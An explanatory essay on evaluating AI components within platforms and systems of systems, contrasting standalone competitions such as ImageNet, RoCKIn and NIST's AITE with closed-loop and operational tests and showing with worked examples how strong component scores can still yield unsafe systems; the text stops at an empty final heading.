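# Testing AI inside platforms and systems of systems, and the limits of standalone competitions

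## What are a platform, a system of systems and a competition-style test?

Developers usually compare AI models by giving each the same task, outside any product, and counting the right answers. Most AI that could hurt someone is part of something larger, such as a car, an aircraft, a clinic's software or a network of military equipment. It takes input from some parts of that larger system and passes output to others, and often to a person. Engineers were testing systems of connected parts long before machine learning, and much of their vocabulary comes from defence. The main question is what anyone can infer about a system from how one of its parts scored when tested outside it.

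A *model* is the trained network alone. An *AI component* is a model plus the code that lets it work as part of a larger product or machine. An *AI-enabled system* is a complete product or machine with at least one AI component. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the US Department of Defense's rules for testing AI in military equipment, applies the term to any software, hardware or tool that operates even partly by AI. A *platform* is a vehicle, aircraft, ship or other machine that carries components and gives them sensors, power and controls. A robot taxi is both a platform and an AI-enabled system, while a chatbot on a bank's website is an AI-enabled system without a platform.

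### One detector in four settings

An object detector is a model that receives a picture and returns boxes, each with a label such as "person". The same detector can be used in very different settings, and what counts as a correct result changes with each one.

Alone, it is a model that somebody scores on a folder of images. People have already marked the right answers by hand, and those answers are the *ground truth*. A box around a real person is a true positive, a box around a shrub is a false positive, and a person without a box is a false negative. Two ratios summarise the result:

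- precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)
- recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

Suppose the images contain 100 people and the detector draws 90 boxes, 81 of them around people. Its precision is 81/90, or 90%, and its recall is 81/100, or 81%. Testers often combine the two into a single number by taking their harmonic mean, which is about 0.85 here. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists this measure as the F1 score. "Correct" means agreement with the labels for each picture, and anyone who has the model, the pictures and the labels can check it.

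Once the detector is connected to a camera, tracking software can link its boxes from one frame to the next to keep a running estimate of where each person is. Each person should now have a single, unbroken track in the right place. If the detector misses a walker in 10 frames out of 100, its recall is 90% however the misses are spread. The tracker can bridge the gaps if the misses come singly, but it may drop the walker if they come in one unbroken run, for example because the walker crossed a patch of shadow. The hardware also matters, because engineers often compress a model to fit it onto a small onboard computer. The Department of Defense tells its testers to consider how such compression or conversion affects the model's behaviour. A test at this level requires the actual camera, recordings from it and the tracking code, so it is usually run by the firm that put them together or by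 an outsider to whom the firm gives access.

The next step is to put the camera, detector and tracker into a drone that searches a hillside for lost walkers and has to land without hitting them. A correct result is now a walker found and a safe landing. A false alarm no longer matters if the operator dismisses it at a glance, and a perfect box no longer helps if it arrives after the drone has come down too far to pull up. The test also covers the operator. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, proposes judging a combination of people and AI by how well the people using it do their job. One sign of success is that the combination does better than the human alone, the AI alone or the previous version of the pair. Testing this requires the aircraft, trained operators, and a place to fly or a good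 simulator. The manufacturer has those, but an outside tester has to secure access. The Department of Defense wants its test organisations to do so early, by having access to training data, trained models and interface documents written into the purchase contract.

In the last example, several such drones report to a network that also takes in radar data and serves a number of command posts. An army runs the drones, an air force runs the radars, and a civilian agency runs one of the posts. The result is correct if a shared display shows every real object once, in roughly the right place, and soon enough for somebody to act on it. If a drone and a radar both locate the same truck, each within its normal margin of error, the display can still show two trucks. None of these organisations can stage a full test alone, because each would have to lend its equipment and crews.

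### What makes something a system of systems

That network is a *system of systems*, but the drone is not, although an engineer would call many of its parts systems. Maier (1998) pointed out in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* that the term, read literally, also fits a personal computer, because a disk drive and a monitor are systems too. He proposed reserving it for wholes whose parts meet two criteria.

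*Operational independence* means that the parts can still do useful work for their own users if someone takes the whole apart. *Managerial independence* means that the parts do work independently, even while they belong to the whole. Different organisations buy them, run them and keep them in service for their own purposes.

The drone's camera, motors and detector meet neither criterion, and nor do the motor, body and sensor of a single missile, which is Maier's example. An air defence network of radars, missile batteries and command centres is a system of systems if its elements can and do operate by themselves. The same kind of network is an ordinary system if one organisation buys and runs everything and removes the duplication that would let an element work alone. Size and distance don't matter, so an ordinary system can spread over hundreds of square miles and a system of systems can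 fit on one warship.

Some cases, such as the International Space Station, fall in between. Different national space agencies built its parts, which looks like managerial independence, but most of those parts could do very little alone. When Maier wrote, one Russian component was essential to keeping all the others in orbit. He thought this mismatch was one source of the project's troubles, because NASA, which put the station together, depended completely on a part whose delivery it could not control.

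The criteria matter for testing because they determine what the people in charge of the whole system can change. Maier argued that when the parts belong to others, the designers of the whole control little except the interfaces, the standards by which the parts exchange messages. In that sense, the Internet consists of its protocols. But users care about what the parts do together, including *emergent behaviour*, which arises from the interaction of parts and which no part shows alone.

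Maier sorted systems of systems into three types according to who controls them. American defence engineers later added a fourth, the acknowledged type, and the international standard *Taxonomy of systems of systems* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2019) now lists all four.

| Type | Who controls it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager runs the whole for a set purpose; the parts could work alone but normally follow the centre | Most integrated air defence networks |
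| Acknowledged | The whole has its own manager, goals and money, but each part keeps its own owner, budget and plans | The US Ballistic Missile Defense System |
| Collaborative | The parts cooperate more or less voluntarily towards an agreed purpose, and no central body can compel them | The Internet |
| Virtual | Nobody manages the whole, and its members have agreed on no common purpose | The World Wide Web; a national economy |

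The directed type only just meets the definition, because its parts spend most of their time under central orders. It still qualifies because they can work with their own resources when the network breaks. In Maier's account, even an anti-aircraft gunner can fall back on a pair of binoculars. The drone network could belong to any of the first three types. It is directed if a single joint commander runs it, acknowledged if a programme office has a budget for the network while the army and the air force keep theirs for the drones and the radars, and collaborative if the three organisations have only agreed to share data. Maier warned against mistaking a collaborative system for a directed one. Managers who do so rely on cooperation between organisations that will not reliably happen.

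### Standalone, open-loop, closed-loop and operational tests

A *standalone test* examines a model or component apart from the system in which it will be used, for example by scoring the detector on a folder of images. Under the Department of Defense's manual, operational testers may examine a model "as a standalone component", but they must also examine it together with the other components, the people who work with it and the system as a whole. As issued in December 2024, the manual mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples, and it leaves out generative AI until test procedures for it mature.

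Tests also differ in whether the component's output affects what comes next. In an *open-loop test*, the tester plays back a recording of an earlier flight or drive, and the software's responses do not affect the rest of the recording. Such a test costs little and is easy to repeat exactly. But as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of training methods for self-driving cars, points out, it cannot measure how errors build up, how a car and other road users affect one another, or whether the software can recover from a mistake.

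In a *closed-loop test*, a component's output changes its own later inputs. *CriticalScenes* (2026) describes how the predictions of a car's planner (the software that chooses the car's path) influence both how the car moves and what it observes next. A simulator or a test track can provide this.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that an open-loop test scores a planner in situations that an expert driver got into, while a closed-loop test scores it in situations that result from its own driving. For example, if a planner steers ten centimetres too far left every second and never corrects for it, its error in an open-loop test stays at ten centimetres, because each new stretch of the recording puts the car back where the human driver had it. In a closed-loop test, the errors add up, and the car is a metre out of position after ten seconds. Open-loop scoring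 can also be too harsh, since it often marks down a good manoeuvre that differs from the recorded one.

A loop can be half closed. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a test for self-driving software, the car under test receives simulated camera views that change as it moves, while all the other vehicles repeat paths recorded from real traffic. This keeps the traffic realistic, but the other vehicles do not react to the test car. If it brakes hard, the lorry behind it does not brake in response.

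A component can be tested in a closed loop without the rest of its system. A detector that steers a simulated drone is in a closed loop, but the real camera, airframe and operator may all be missing from the test.

An *operational test* tries out the complete system with its real users in realistic conditions. In the United States, section 139 of *Title 10*, the part of the U.S. Code that governs the armed forces, defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable for use by "typical military users". The definition covers key components as well as whole weapons, so a part can also have an operational test if it is tested in the field with ordinary soldiers. For major weapons programmes, the U.S. Code also bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct the test, unless the plan is for them to operate, maintain or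 support the system in combat too. A civilian counterpart would be a trial of diagnostic software on a working ward, with the nurses and doctors who will use it.

### Competitive and standalone are two different things

A *competition-style evaluation* is a test in which several entrants do the same task under the same rules and are ranked by a common score. It resembles a benchmark, which Cohn's *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* describes as a dataset on which researchers compare methods. A competition usually needs such a dataset too, but it also has an outside organiser who sets the task, several entrants, and often a workshop where they discuss what went wrong.

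The best-known example is the ImageNet challenge, an image-recognition contest that ran every year from 2010 to 2017. The organisers published pictures for training, withheld the labels of the test pictures, and scored entrants' answers on a server. According to the National Academies, a network named AlexNet won in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, more than ten percentage points below the runner-up's. An error meant that the right label was not among the model's five best guesses. Similar deep neural networks led the contest from then on.

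Being competitive and being standalone are separate properties of a test, though people tend to treat them as one because familiar contests such as ImageNet have both. Cohn notes that robot competitions are among the few that test integrated systems. Each entrant is a whole robot, with its sensors, motors and software, and it wins or loses as a whole. A developer who checks a detector on held-back images, without comparing it with rivals, is running a standalone test that isn't a competition.

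| | Part taken out of its system | Part left in its system |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants ranked | Image-recognition contest | Robot competition |
| No ranking | Developer's own check on held-back images | Operational test of a drone |

The difference is also independent of the distinction between a functionality benchmark, which tests a single capability such as spotting obstacles, and a task benchmark, which tests whether a complete system achieves something useful.

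People who doubt that a detector's leaderboard rank indicates much about a drone's safety are objecting to the left-hand column of that table. An organiser could address much of the objection and still hold a contest by installing each entrant's detector in the same drone, flying the same searches with the same operators, and ranking the results. Removing the leaderboard but still testing detectors on the folder of images would not address the objection.

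## What does a competition measure well, and what does it hold fixed?

The best argument for competitions is that they make it hard for an entrant to have seen the answers beforehand. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) make this argument for generative AI, which produces text or pictures, in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. They wrote the paper at Kaggle, a Google-owned company that hosts such contests, so they have a stake in the conclusion, but the problem they describe is real. A large language model learns from so much text that outsiders often can't tell whether it included a test question or one much like it. The Kaggle team found that every major language model it had tried had learned the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets in detail.

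*Leakage* here means any route by which a model gets information it should not have during a test. The best-known route is test questions in the training data, but others are less obvious. For a contest to find alien signals in radio telescope recordings, the organisers made artificial signals, matched their average and spread to the background noise, and mixed them in. But the code for the artificial signals used 16-bit numbers while the background used 32-bit numbers, and the tiny difference in rounding revealed which recordings contained a signal.

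A competition can close many of these routes. The organiser can keep the test data offline and run every entry on an isolated machine, so that the questions never reach a model developer's servers. All the teams work on the task in the same period, so it is equally new to everyone. A test whose answers nobody has yet is better still. In the CAFA 5 challenge, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of certain proteins before any laboratory had established them, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published results. The Konwinski Prize, a contest for models that repair software, freezes the entries for three months and then scores them on problems that programmers reported during that time.

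Having many entrants also helps, because thousands of teams try different approaches under the same conditions and someone usually spots a leak quickly. Rankings can also hold up on new data. Sculley and colleagues cite research in which ImageNet models kept nearly the same order on new pictures, even though researchers had reused the old ones for years.

All this is good reason to trust a competition score as a measure of the task the organiser set. Whether that task resembles real use is a separate question, which Sculley and colleagues say still needs research. They give one encouraging example, a contest to predict how fast the RNA in vaccines breaks down, where the hosts confirmed that the winning methods also worked on much longer molecules. They also respond to the objection that performance in real products is the most valid test. They concede that specialised users have to do their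 own testing, but argue that without controlled, shared tests the field would lose common knowledge of why models succeed or fail. That is a good reason to keep holding competitions, but a competition score still can't replace a test of the product.

### Fairness rules for machines

With physical machines, the test conditions can change by themselves. Avrin's *Assessing artificial intelligence capabilities* describes how LNE, France's national laboratory for metrology (the science of measurement), deals with this. LNE has carried out more than 950 evaluations of AI systems since 2008.

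LNE's first rule is that entrants should compete at the same time, or at least within the same day or two, because no outdoor test is exactly repeatable. The evaluator sets limits beforehand for conditions that could affect the result, such as rain or glare, and decides what to do if the weather exceeds them. Entrants must also know nothing in advance about the test site or the test data. This applies even to machines that do not learn, since their developers could tune them to the site by hand. The evaluator must be a neutral third party with expertise in measuring such systems and no conflict of interest.

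LNE wants the evaluator to also publish the test data after the results are out, so that others can reproduce the measurement. Sculley and colleagues, by contrast, consider a test no longer usable once anyone has put it online. An organiser could satisfy both by preparing a new test each time, but scores from different years would then come from different tests. Avrin wants recurring campaigns with similar sites and data so that developers and funders can see whether the technology has improved.

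### What every entrant gets alike

A fair contest gives every entrant the same task and keeps many other conditions the same too. The rules of RoCKIn, an EU-funded robot competition with events in 2014 and 2015, are detailed enough to show how many. The examples below are from its household contest and draw on *Competitions for Benchmarking* (Amigoni, Bastianelli and colleagues, 2015) and *RoCKIn@Home*, a chapter on the rules.

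| | In the contest | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every robot gets pictures of the visitor at the door from the same fixed camera | Each home has a different camera, in a different place, with its own dirt on the lens |
| Interfaces | The robot turns "go to the living room" into a command in a set format, with an action and a goal | The next component may need something more, such as how sure the robot is of what it heard |
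| Time limits | Live commands come about 15 seconds apart | Somebody may shout "stop" while the robot is still working on the last sentence |
| Users | One person speaks the live commands for all teams, who know part of the vocabulary beforehand | People have different voices, mumble, and change their wording when the robot misunderstands |
| Surroundings | A rulebook specifies the rooms, wall materials and furniture, and teams can map them during the set-up days | People move the furniture, and nobody tells the robot |

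Even in this flat, conditions were not perfectly constant. The light could change between a robot's calibration and its test, and the camera pictures arrived over a wireless link, which made an apparently simple recognition job harder. The chapter on the household rules lists these among the practical difficulties that separate such a contest from a test on a folder of images.

### Why fairness and realism pull apart

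The organiser of a contest wants differences in score to reflect differences between entrants, so has to keep other conditions the same for all of them. In Avrin's example, one robot can't be made to work in pouring rain while its rival works in full sun. But a buyer may want to know how well a robot works in the rain.

Suppose two weeding robots compete. In dry weather, robot A clears 95% of its rows and robot B clears 90%. In rain, A clears 40% and B clears 85%. A wins a contest held on a dry day. But on a farm where it rains on one working day in ten, both average 89.5%, and on a wetter farm B is the better choice.

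If the organiser left the weather to chance and each team ran on three days drawn at random, with rain on one day in five, about half the teams would never run in rain, and the ranking would depend a good deal on luck. Testing every robot in both rain and dry weather would be fair and realistic, but it would double the number of runs. Weather is also only one condition among many, and ten conditions with two settings each make 1,024 combinations.

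Realism and reproducibility conflict largely because of cost, and organisers settle the conflict by keeping most conditions constant. Avrin describes LNE's good practice as mainly a search for a compromise between the two, and ranks datasets and simulators above physical test sites for repeatability but below them for realism. Lima (2017), in *The RoCKIn Project*, acknowledges that his own competition might not fully test a robot's ability to adapt to the unexpected, because each run had the same conditions. Cohn warns that competitions can also draw researchers towards problems that are easy to assess in a contest, although organisers typically make the tasks more realistic from one year to the next.

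### How RoCKIn scored tasks and functions

RoCKIn had two settings. In one, a robot helped "Granny Annie", an elderly woman played by a member of the public or the organising staff, in a furnished flat. In the other, it fetched and processed parts in a small mock factory. The first event, in Toulouse in November 2014, drew seven household teams and three factory teams.

RoCKIn's task benchmarks tested complete robots. In one household task, the robot had to come when Granny Annie called, understand her commands, operate the right devices, find the right objects and bring them to her. The referees counted how many of these goals it achieved. They also recorded penalties for errors such as bumping into furniture or dropping an object, and disqualified a robot for acts such as hitting Granny Annie. *RoCKIn@Work* (Bischoff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2017) describes the same scheme for the factory.

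The competition ranked robots first by the number of goals they achieved, then by penalties, and then by time. A robot that achieved all five goals but hit the furniture on every trip therefore ranked above one that achieved four and touched nothing. That is a defensible way to reward progress in robotics, but the winner of a test of complete robots is not necessarily the safest robot in it.

In 2014, only a team's best run counted, and household teams could attempt each task up to five times. A robot that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts, so a best-run score can hide a lot of unreliability. Lima describes a system that instead averages scores over several runs, which rewards consistent performance.

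A functionality benchmark scores one capability of a robot, and the difficulty is keeping the rest of the robot from affecting that score. *RoCKIn and the European Robotics League* (Lima, Nardi and colleagues, 2016) explains this with grasping. If a robot has to drive up to a table, find a cup and pick it up, it may fail because of where the wheels stopped or what the camera saw. To test only the grasp, the tester puts the robot in a known position and tells it exactly where the cup is and what shape it has.

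RoCKIn's object-perception test followed this approach. The organisers placed ten randomly chosen household objects on a table whose position the robots knew, and each team had four attempts at naming them. In the speech test, the robots received audio files on a USB stick and then heard a person's voice from a single loudspeaker. The robots had to identify the action in each command, such as "put", and its arguments, such as "jar" and "table".

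The best team in the 2014 object test classified 90% of the objects correctly, and the other three teams with published results managed 80%, 70% and 30%. Speech was much harder. Across its four runs, the leading team identified between 62% and 76% of the actions but only between 3% and 28% of the arguments. A robot with those scores would often recognize an instruction to fetch something but rarely identify what to fetch. In the task benchmarks, the teams did well on navigation goals and had more difficulty with the others.

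Those figures come from one small event. Robots failed to start in 7 of the 76 runs, and only 52 runs had complete recordings. Amigoni and colleagues judged the data too few to establish whether the differences between teams were statistically significant.

### Why the designers wanted both

A score for the whole robot gives little help to the engineer who has to improve it. In an older competition, RoboCup@Home, some navigation marks became available only after the robot had completed another task, so teams' low navigation scores partly reflected failures on that other task. A functionality benchmark avoids this confusion by testing one ability separately.

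Testing modules separately also leaves out how well they work together. Lima and colleagues point out that a module can do well alone and badly in the integrated robot, and that no set of functionality benchmarks can measure how well the modules are integrated. They therefore ran both functionality and task benchmarks, and proposed a way to calculate how much each function contributes to a task.

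Their method uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. The calculation adds the functions to the robot one at a time, in every possible order, and notes how much the task score rises when each one joins. A function's value is its average rise:

Φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [ν(C ∪ i) − ν(C)]

Here n is the number of functions, C is the set of functions that come before function i in a given order, ν is the task score of a set of functions, and the sum runs over all n! orders. Suppose a robot scores 10 with both navigation and speech, 4 with navigation alone and 0 with speech alone. If navigation comes first, it adds 4 and speech adds 6. If speech comes first, it adds 0 and navigation adds 10. Averaged over the two orders, navigation adds 7 and speech adds 3.

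The example also shows why we can't simply add up functionality scores. Speech adds 6 points to the task score if the robot can move, but none if it can't. The method needs a task score for every combination of functions, which is 16 scores for a robot with four functions. No ordinary contest produces this full set, because teams bring complete robots.

RoCKIn's published results for its second event, held in Lisbon in November 2015, are consistent with the designers' view. In the household contest, the University of Birmingham's team won the object-perception test and a team from Erlangen-Nürnberg won the speech test, but neither won any of the three tasks. Those went to the two teams that had placed first and second in navigation. In the factory contest, a team from Liverpool won two of the three functionality benchmarks and two of the three tasks. Nobody won the third task, drilling a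 plate. Nine household teams and three factory teams are too few to prove the designers right, and a team that wins only on speech may simply have put all its effort into speech.

### From one competition to METRICS

The European Commission later funded METRICS, a larger project on similar lines. CORDIS's final report on the project, *Metrological Evaluation and Testing of Robots in International CompetitionS*, describes four competitions. LNE was one of three partners that defined the competitions' common method.

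| Competition | What the robots do | Teams in the two official campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| HEART-MET | Assist people | 22 in total |
| RAMI | Inspect structures from the air and under water | 13, then 23 |
| ACRE | Remove weeds | 10, then 11 |
| ADAPT | Help to assemble parts | 7, then 8 |

Each campaign had a field part, with robots at a physical test site, and a second part in which teams worked on data recorded during the field tests. More than 100 teams took part, and the field campaigns evaluated more than 50 robots. The second part let AI researchers without a robot compete on data from real machines, but it was an open-loop test, so their systems' outputs could not affect what the robots did.

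RoCKIn shows that a contest can rank complete robots and still reveal something about their parts. *The RoboCup Logistics League as a Holistic Multi-Robot Smart Factory Benchmark* (2015) describes a contest that goes further by scoring a whole group of robots in a factory setting, including how well they coordinate. Ranking is therefore not the main obstacle to learning about a system. If a contest for complete robots includes only one speaker or only dry weather, the organiser can add speakers or weather conditions by doing more runs. A contest for detached parts lacks the rest of the system, and more test cases do not supply it. For example, a detector tested on photographs has no aircraft to steer, however many photographs are added, and in AlphaDogfight, a contest between AI pilots, the aircraft itself was simulated.

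### The NIST platform

New public test programmes still often begin by testing a model on its own. In July 2026, the US standards institute NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE (NIST, 2026). Organisations submit a task along with data that nobody else can see, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models on the hidden data and publishes a leaderboard. This provides much of what Sculley and colleagues and LNE ask for, including secret data, the same scoring for everyone and a neutral host. NIST eventually wants to offer hundreds of tests.

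AITE started with three tests and results from a single example model. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the model receives text and images in all three tests and returns text. The first test concerns the control of quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons, and has 641 trials. The second has 10,000 trials on checking variants in the human genome. The third has 3,000 trials on spotting public safety events in video, and is the easiest to compare with a system in use.

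NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) sets out the procedure. The model receives three still frames from a scripted video and a fixed prompt, and answers yes or no to whether they show evidence of an event. NIST then combines the two kinds of error:

- cost = share of events missed + β × share of non-events reported as events
- β = (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) × (non-events ÷ events)

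NIST assumes that 1% of cases are real events and that a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a miss, so β is 20 × 99, or 1,980. A model that always answers "no" misses every event and scores 1, where lower is better. If half of the 3,000 trials contain no event, a model that catches every event but raises one false alarm scores 1,980 ÷ 1,500, or 1.32, and ranks below the model that always answers "no". If a miss were instead 20 times as bad as a false alarm, β would be about 5 and the same model would score about 0.003, which is close to perfect.

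The right weighting depends on the control room, for example on whether false alarms are so frequent that the dispatcher stops looking. The test uses a number in place of a dispatcher.

It also has no live video. When a trial contains an event, the three frames show its start, middle and end, so somebody has already worked out when the event happened. In a control room, another component would have to pick those frames out of hours of footage from many cameras, and it could pick the wrong ones. The score also doesn't depend on how long the model takes to answer.

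NIST presents the task as a basic ability and plans to add harder ones. It also warns users in its *FAQs* not to expect similar results on new data and tasks, and suggests that some generalisation may become possible with many more datasets. More datasets would show how a model handles other kinds of pictures and questions. To find out whether the control room sends help sooner, somebody would have to test the model there, with live cameras and a dispatcher.

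## Why can good components make an unsafe system?

The simplest way to get from component scores to a system score is to multiply them. Suppose a system works only if all its parts work, an arrangement that engineers call *in series*. Suppose also that the parts fail independently, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. Then

R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where R is the probability that the system works and each p is the probability that one part works. Five parts that each work 99% of the time all work 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, of the time. A hundred such parts all work only 37% of the time.

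The figure changes when failures are not independent. If the five parts always fail at the same time, perhaps because they share a power supply, the system works 99% of the time. If no two of them ever fail together, it works 95% of the time.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations misuse this kind of arithmetic. They multiply the failure probabilities of the parts, often taking the manufacturer's word for each one, and then ignore the risk because the product is tiny. Even when the arithmetic is correct, each p has to be the probability that a part does what this particular system needs, with the inputs it will get there. A standalone score often differs from that probability.

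### An average hides which errors matter

Suppose a car's tracking software can bridge a gap of up to four frames in which the detector misses a pedestrian, but the car fails to brake if the detector misses five in a row. A contest scores two detectors by the share of frames in which they find the pedestrian, and both raise equally few false alarms.

Detector A misses 1% of frames, always in runs of ten, so a run begins about once in 1,000 frames. Every run is long enough to cause a failure by stopping the car from braking.

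Detector B misses 5% of frames, each one independently. For a run of at least five misses to begin at a given frame, B must have found the pedestrian in the frame before (probability 0.95) and then miss five times (0.05 each time):

0.95 × 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

That is about once in 3.4 million frames.

A wins the contest by 99% to 95%, but the car with A fails about 3,400 times as often as the car with B. At ten frames a second, it fails once for every 100 seconds that a pedestrian is in view, compared with once for every 94 hours for the car with B.

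The result depends on the car as well as on the detectors. If the number of missed frames that the car can tolerate changes, the ranking may reverse:

| Misses in a row that stop the car from braking | With A, a failure begins once in | With B, a failure begins once in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 frames | 21 frames |
| 2 | 1,000 frames | 420 frames |
| 3 | 1,000 frames | 8,400 frames |
| 5 | 1,000 frames | 3.4 million frames |
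| 11 | Never | Over 200 trillion frames |

A buyer who knows only the two contest scores can't tell which row applies. The number depends on the car's speed, brakes and tracking software. Measuring the lengths of the runs requires testing the detector on video rather than on unrelated photographs. Real detectors don't fit either case exactly, but their misses probably cluster to some degree because consecutive frames look alike.

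Errors can also cluster by distance. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied software of the kind used in self-driving cars, in which one model estimates distances by comparing images from two cameras and another uses those estimates to find cars. They replaced the distance model with one that had a lower average error (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the car detector to work with it. The car detector's score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 39.9 to 38.8 out of 100. The drop was small, but a second type of car detector lost about as much. The new distance model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, and most of the cars were relatively far away.

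### Neighbouring parts change the inputs

The same system's pedestrian detector also used the distance estimates. Wu and colleagues scored it only on people within 20 metres, where the new distance model was better and should have helped. But one version's score fell from 34.4 to 27.6, and another's hardly changed.

The researchers attribute the fall to how the pedestrian detector was trained. Its training data included people further away, whose outlines the new distance model made noisier, so the detector probably learned less accurately what a person looks like. When the researchers trained it only on nearby people, switching to the new distance model raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2. The same change to the distance model therefore hurt or helped depending on what the detector was trained on.

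A component's inputs can change whenever a neighbouring component is updated. Even fixing an error can do harm if another part was cancelling it out. Suppose a camera reports every obstacle as one metre nearer than it is, and the braking software stops the car one metre too late, so the car stops in the right place. If the supplier then corrects the camera, the camera scores better but the car overshoots by a metre.

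### Actions feed back into later inputs

Errors can build up in a closed loop, as with the planner that drifts to the left. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how fast they can build up when a controller learns by copying an expert's recorded actions.

Let ε be the probability that the controller picks a wrong action in a situation the expert encountered, which an open-loop test on the expert's recordings measures. If an error spoiled only the step in which it occurred, the expected number of wrong steps in a task of H steps would be εH. But a wrong action can put the car somewhere the expert never went, such as halfway onto the verge, where the controller has no example to copy. In the worst case it never recovers, and every remaining step goes wrong too.

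Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it costs H − t + 1, the number of steps left including that one. Adding this up over all the steps gives

expected cost = Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) × (H − t + 1) ≤ min(H, εH²)

So the total error can grow with the square of the length of the task. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the total is about 0.5 for a task of 100 steps and about 48 for a task of 1,000 steps, which is nearly a hundred times as much error for a task ten times as long. Without feedback, the totals would be 0.01 and 0.1.

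Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that, for a given number of demonstrations, no learning method can avoid this quadratic growth in every case without further assumptions. This holds even if the controller can ask the expert for advice during practice.

This is a worst case, though, and errors do less damage in many tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the loss need only grow in proportion to H if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the controller follows one rule throughout, and its developers train it with a suitable measure of error. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the controller's loss as a share of the total reward. The loss also depends heavily on whether the controller can recover from one bad action. A car that drifts a little on a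 wide, empty road can steer back, but the same drift on a mountain road may cause a crash.

Language models have their own feedback problem, because a model's earlier answers become part of the text it works from. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the series formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently, it gets all t steps right with probability pᵗ. A model that is right on 99% of steps has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% this rises to about 690 steps.

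They then tested whether p stays constant. Models had to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, and the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were also affected, but models that reasoned before answering were not. The effect therefore depends on the model and is not inherent to long tasks, and a test of single steps would not reveal which models have it.

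### Delays add up

Before a car starts to slow down, it travels a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the total delay in its system. Suppose the camera takes 50 milliseconds to deliver a frame, the detector takes 80, the tracker takes 170 to confirm that the object is real, and the planner and the brakes take 100 each. No single delay looks alarming, but they add up to half a second, during which a car travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) covers 10 metres.

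Suppose the manufacturer fits a more accurate detector that needs 120 milliseconds per frame. This adds 40 milliseconds of delay to the first frame, or 80 centimetres of travel. If the camera delivers a frame every 100 milliseconds, the detector then falls another 20 milliseconds behind with each frame. After 50 frames, it is an extra second behind, which is 20 metres of road. The engineers can make it skip frames, but then five missed frames in a row span more time than before. A contest without a time limit would not reveal these problems, because every box is correct for its own frame.

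### Errors coincide

People often add a second component to catch the errors of the first. If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians, independently, both miss the same one only once in 10,000 times. In general, for two detectors with the same miss rate q,

P(both miss) = q² + ρ × q(1 − q)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If ρ is only 0.1, both miss about once in 900 times, and if it is 0.5, about once in 200. Fog, darkness or an unusual coat could easily produce that sort of correlation, and neither detector's own score would show it.

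Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5% right. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made errors independently, their majority vote would be right 99.6% of the time.

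Buying models from different suppliers may reduce shared errors, but the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they had the same developer or underlying design, and when they were more accurate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found no clear difference in error correlation between models of the same family and models of different families. Across all 15 models, the average correlation was 0.83, or about 0.65 when the researchers limited the influence of extreme questions. The models may have learned the same mistakes from similar text, but the data are not enough to establish the cause.

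### Parts rest on different assumptions about each other

Suppose a car's obstacle detector returns an empty list both when it finds no obstacle and when the camera has sent no picture. Its developers consider this correct, since in both cases there is nothing to report. The planner's developers assume that an empty list means a clear road. Each component passes its own tests, but if the camera stops sending pictures, the car keeps driving even when there is an obstacle ahead.

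A component can also become unsafe in a new machine when people rely on assumptions that held in the old one. Kroll and colleagues recount how Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and argued to regulators that its success in a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence of its safety. The system in the airliner differed in key ways that nobody told the pilots about. Fatal crashes followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

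AI agents (here, language models that can take actions through software) have similar trouble when they work in groups. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises work by Cemri and colleagues, who examined seven frameworks for dividing work among agents, using more than 200 tasks, and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. One group of failures consisted of conflicting assumptions, breakdowns in the flow of information, and agents not passing on context they had. Rewording the agents' instructions was not enough to fix the failures.

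### Safety as an emergent property

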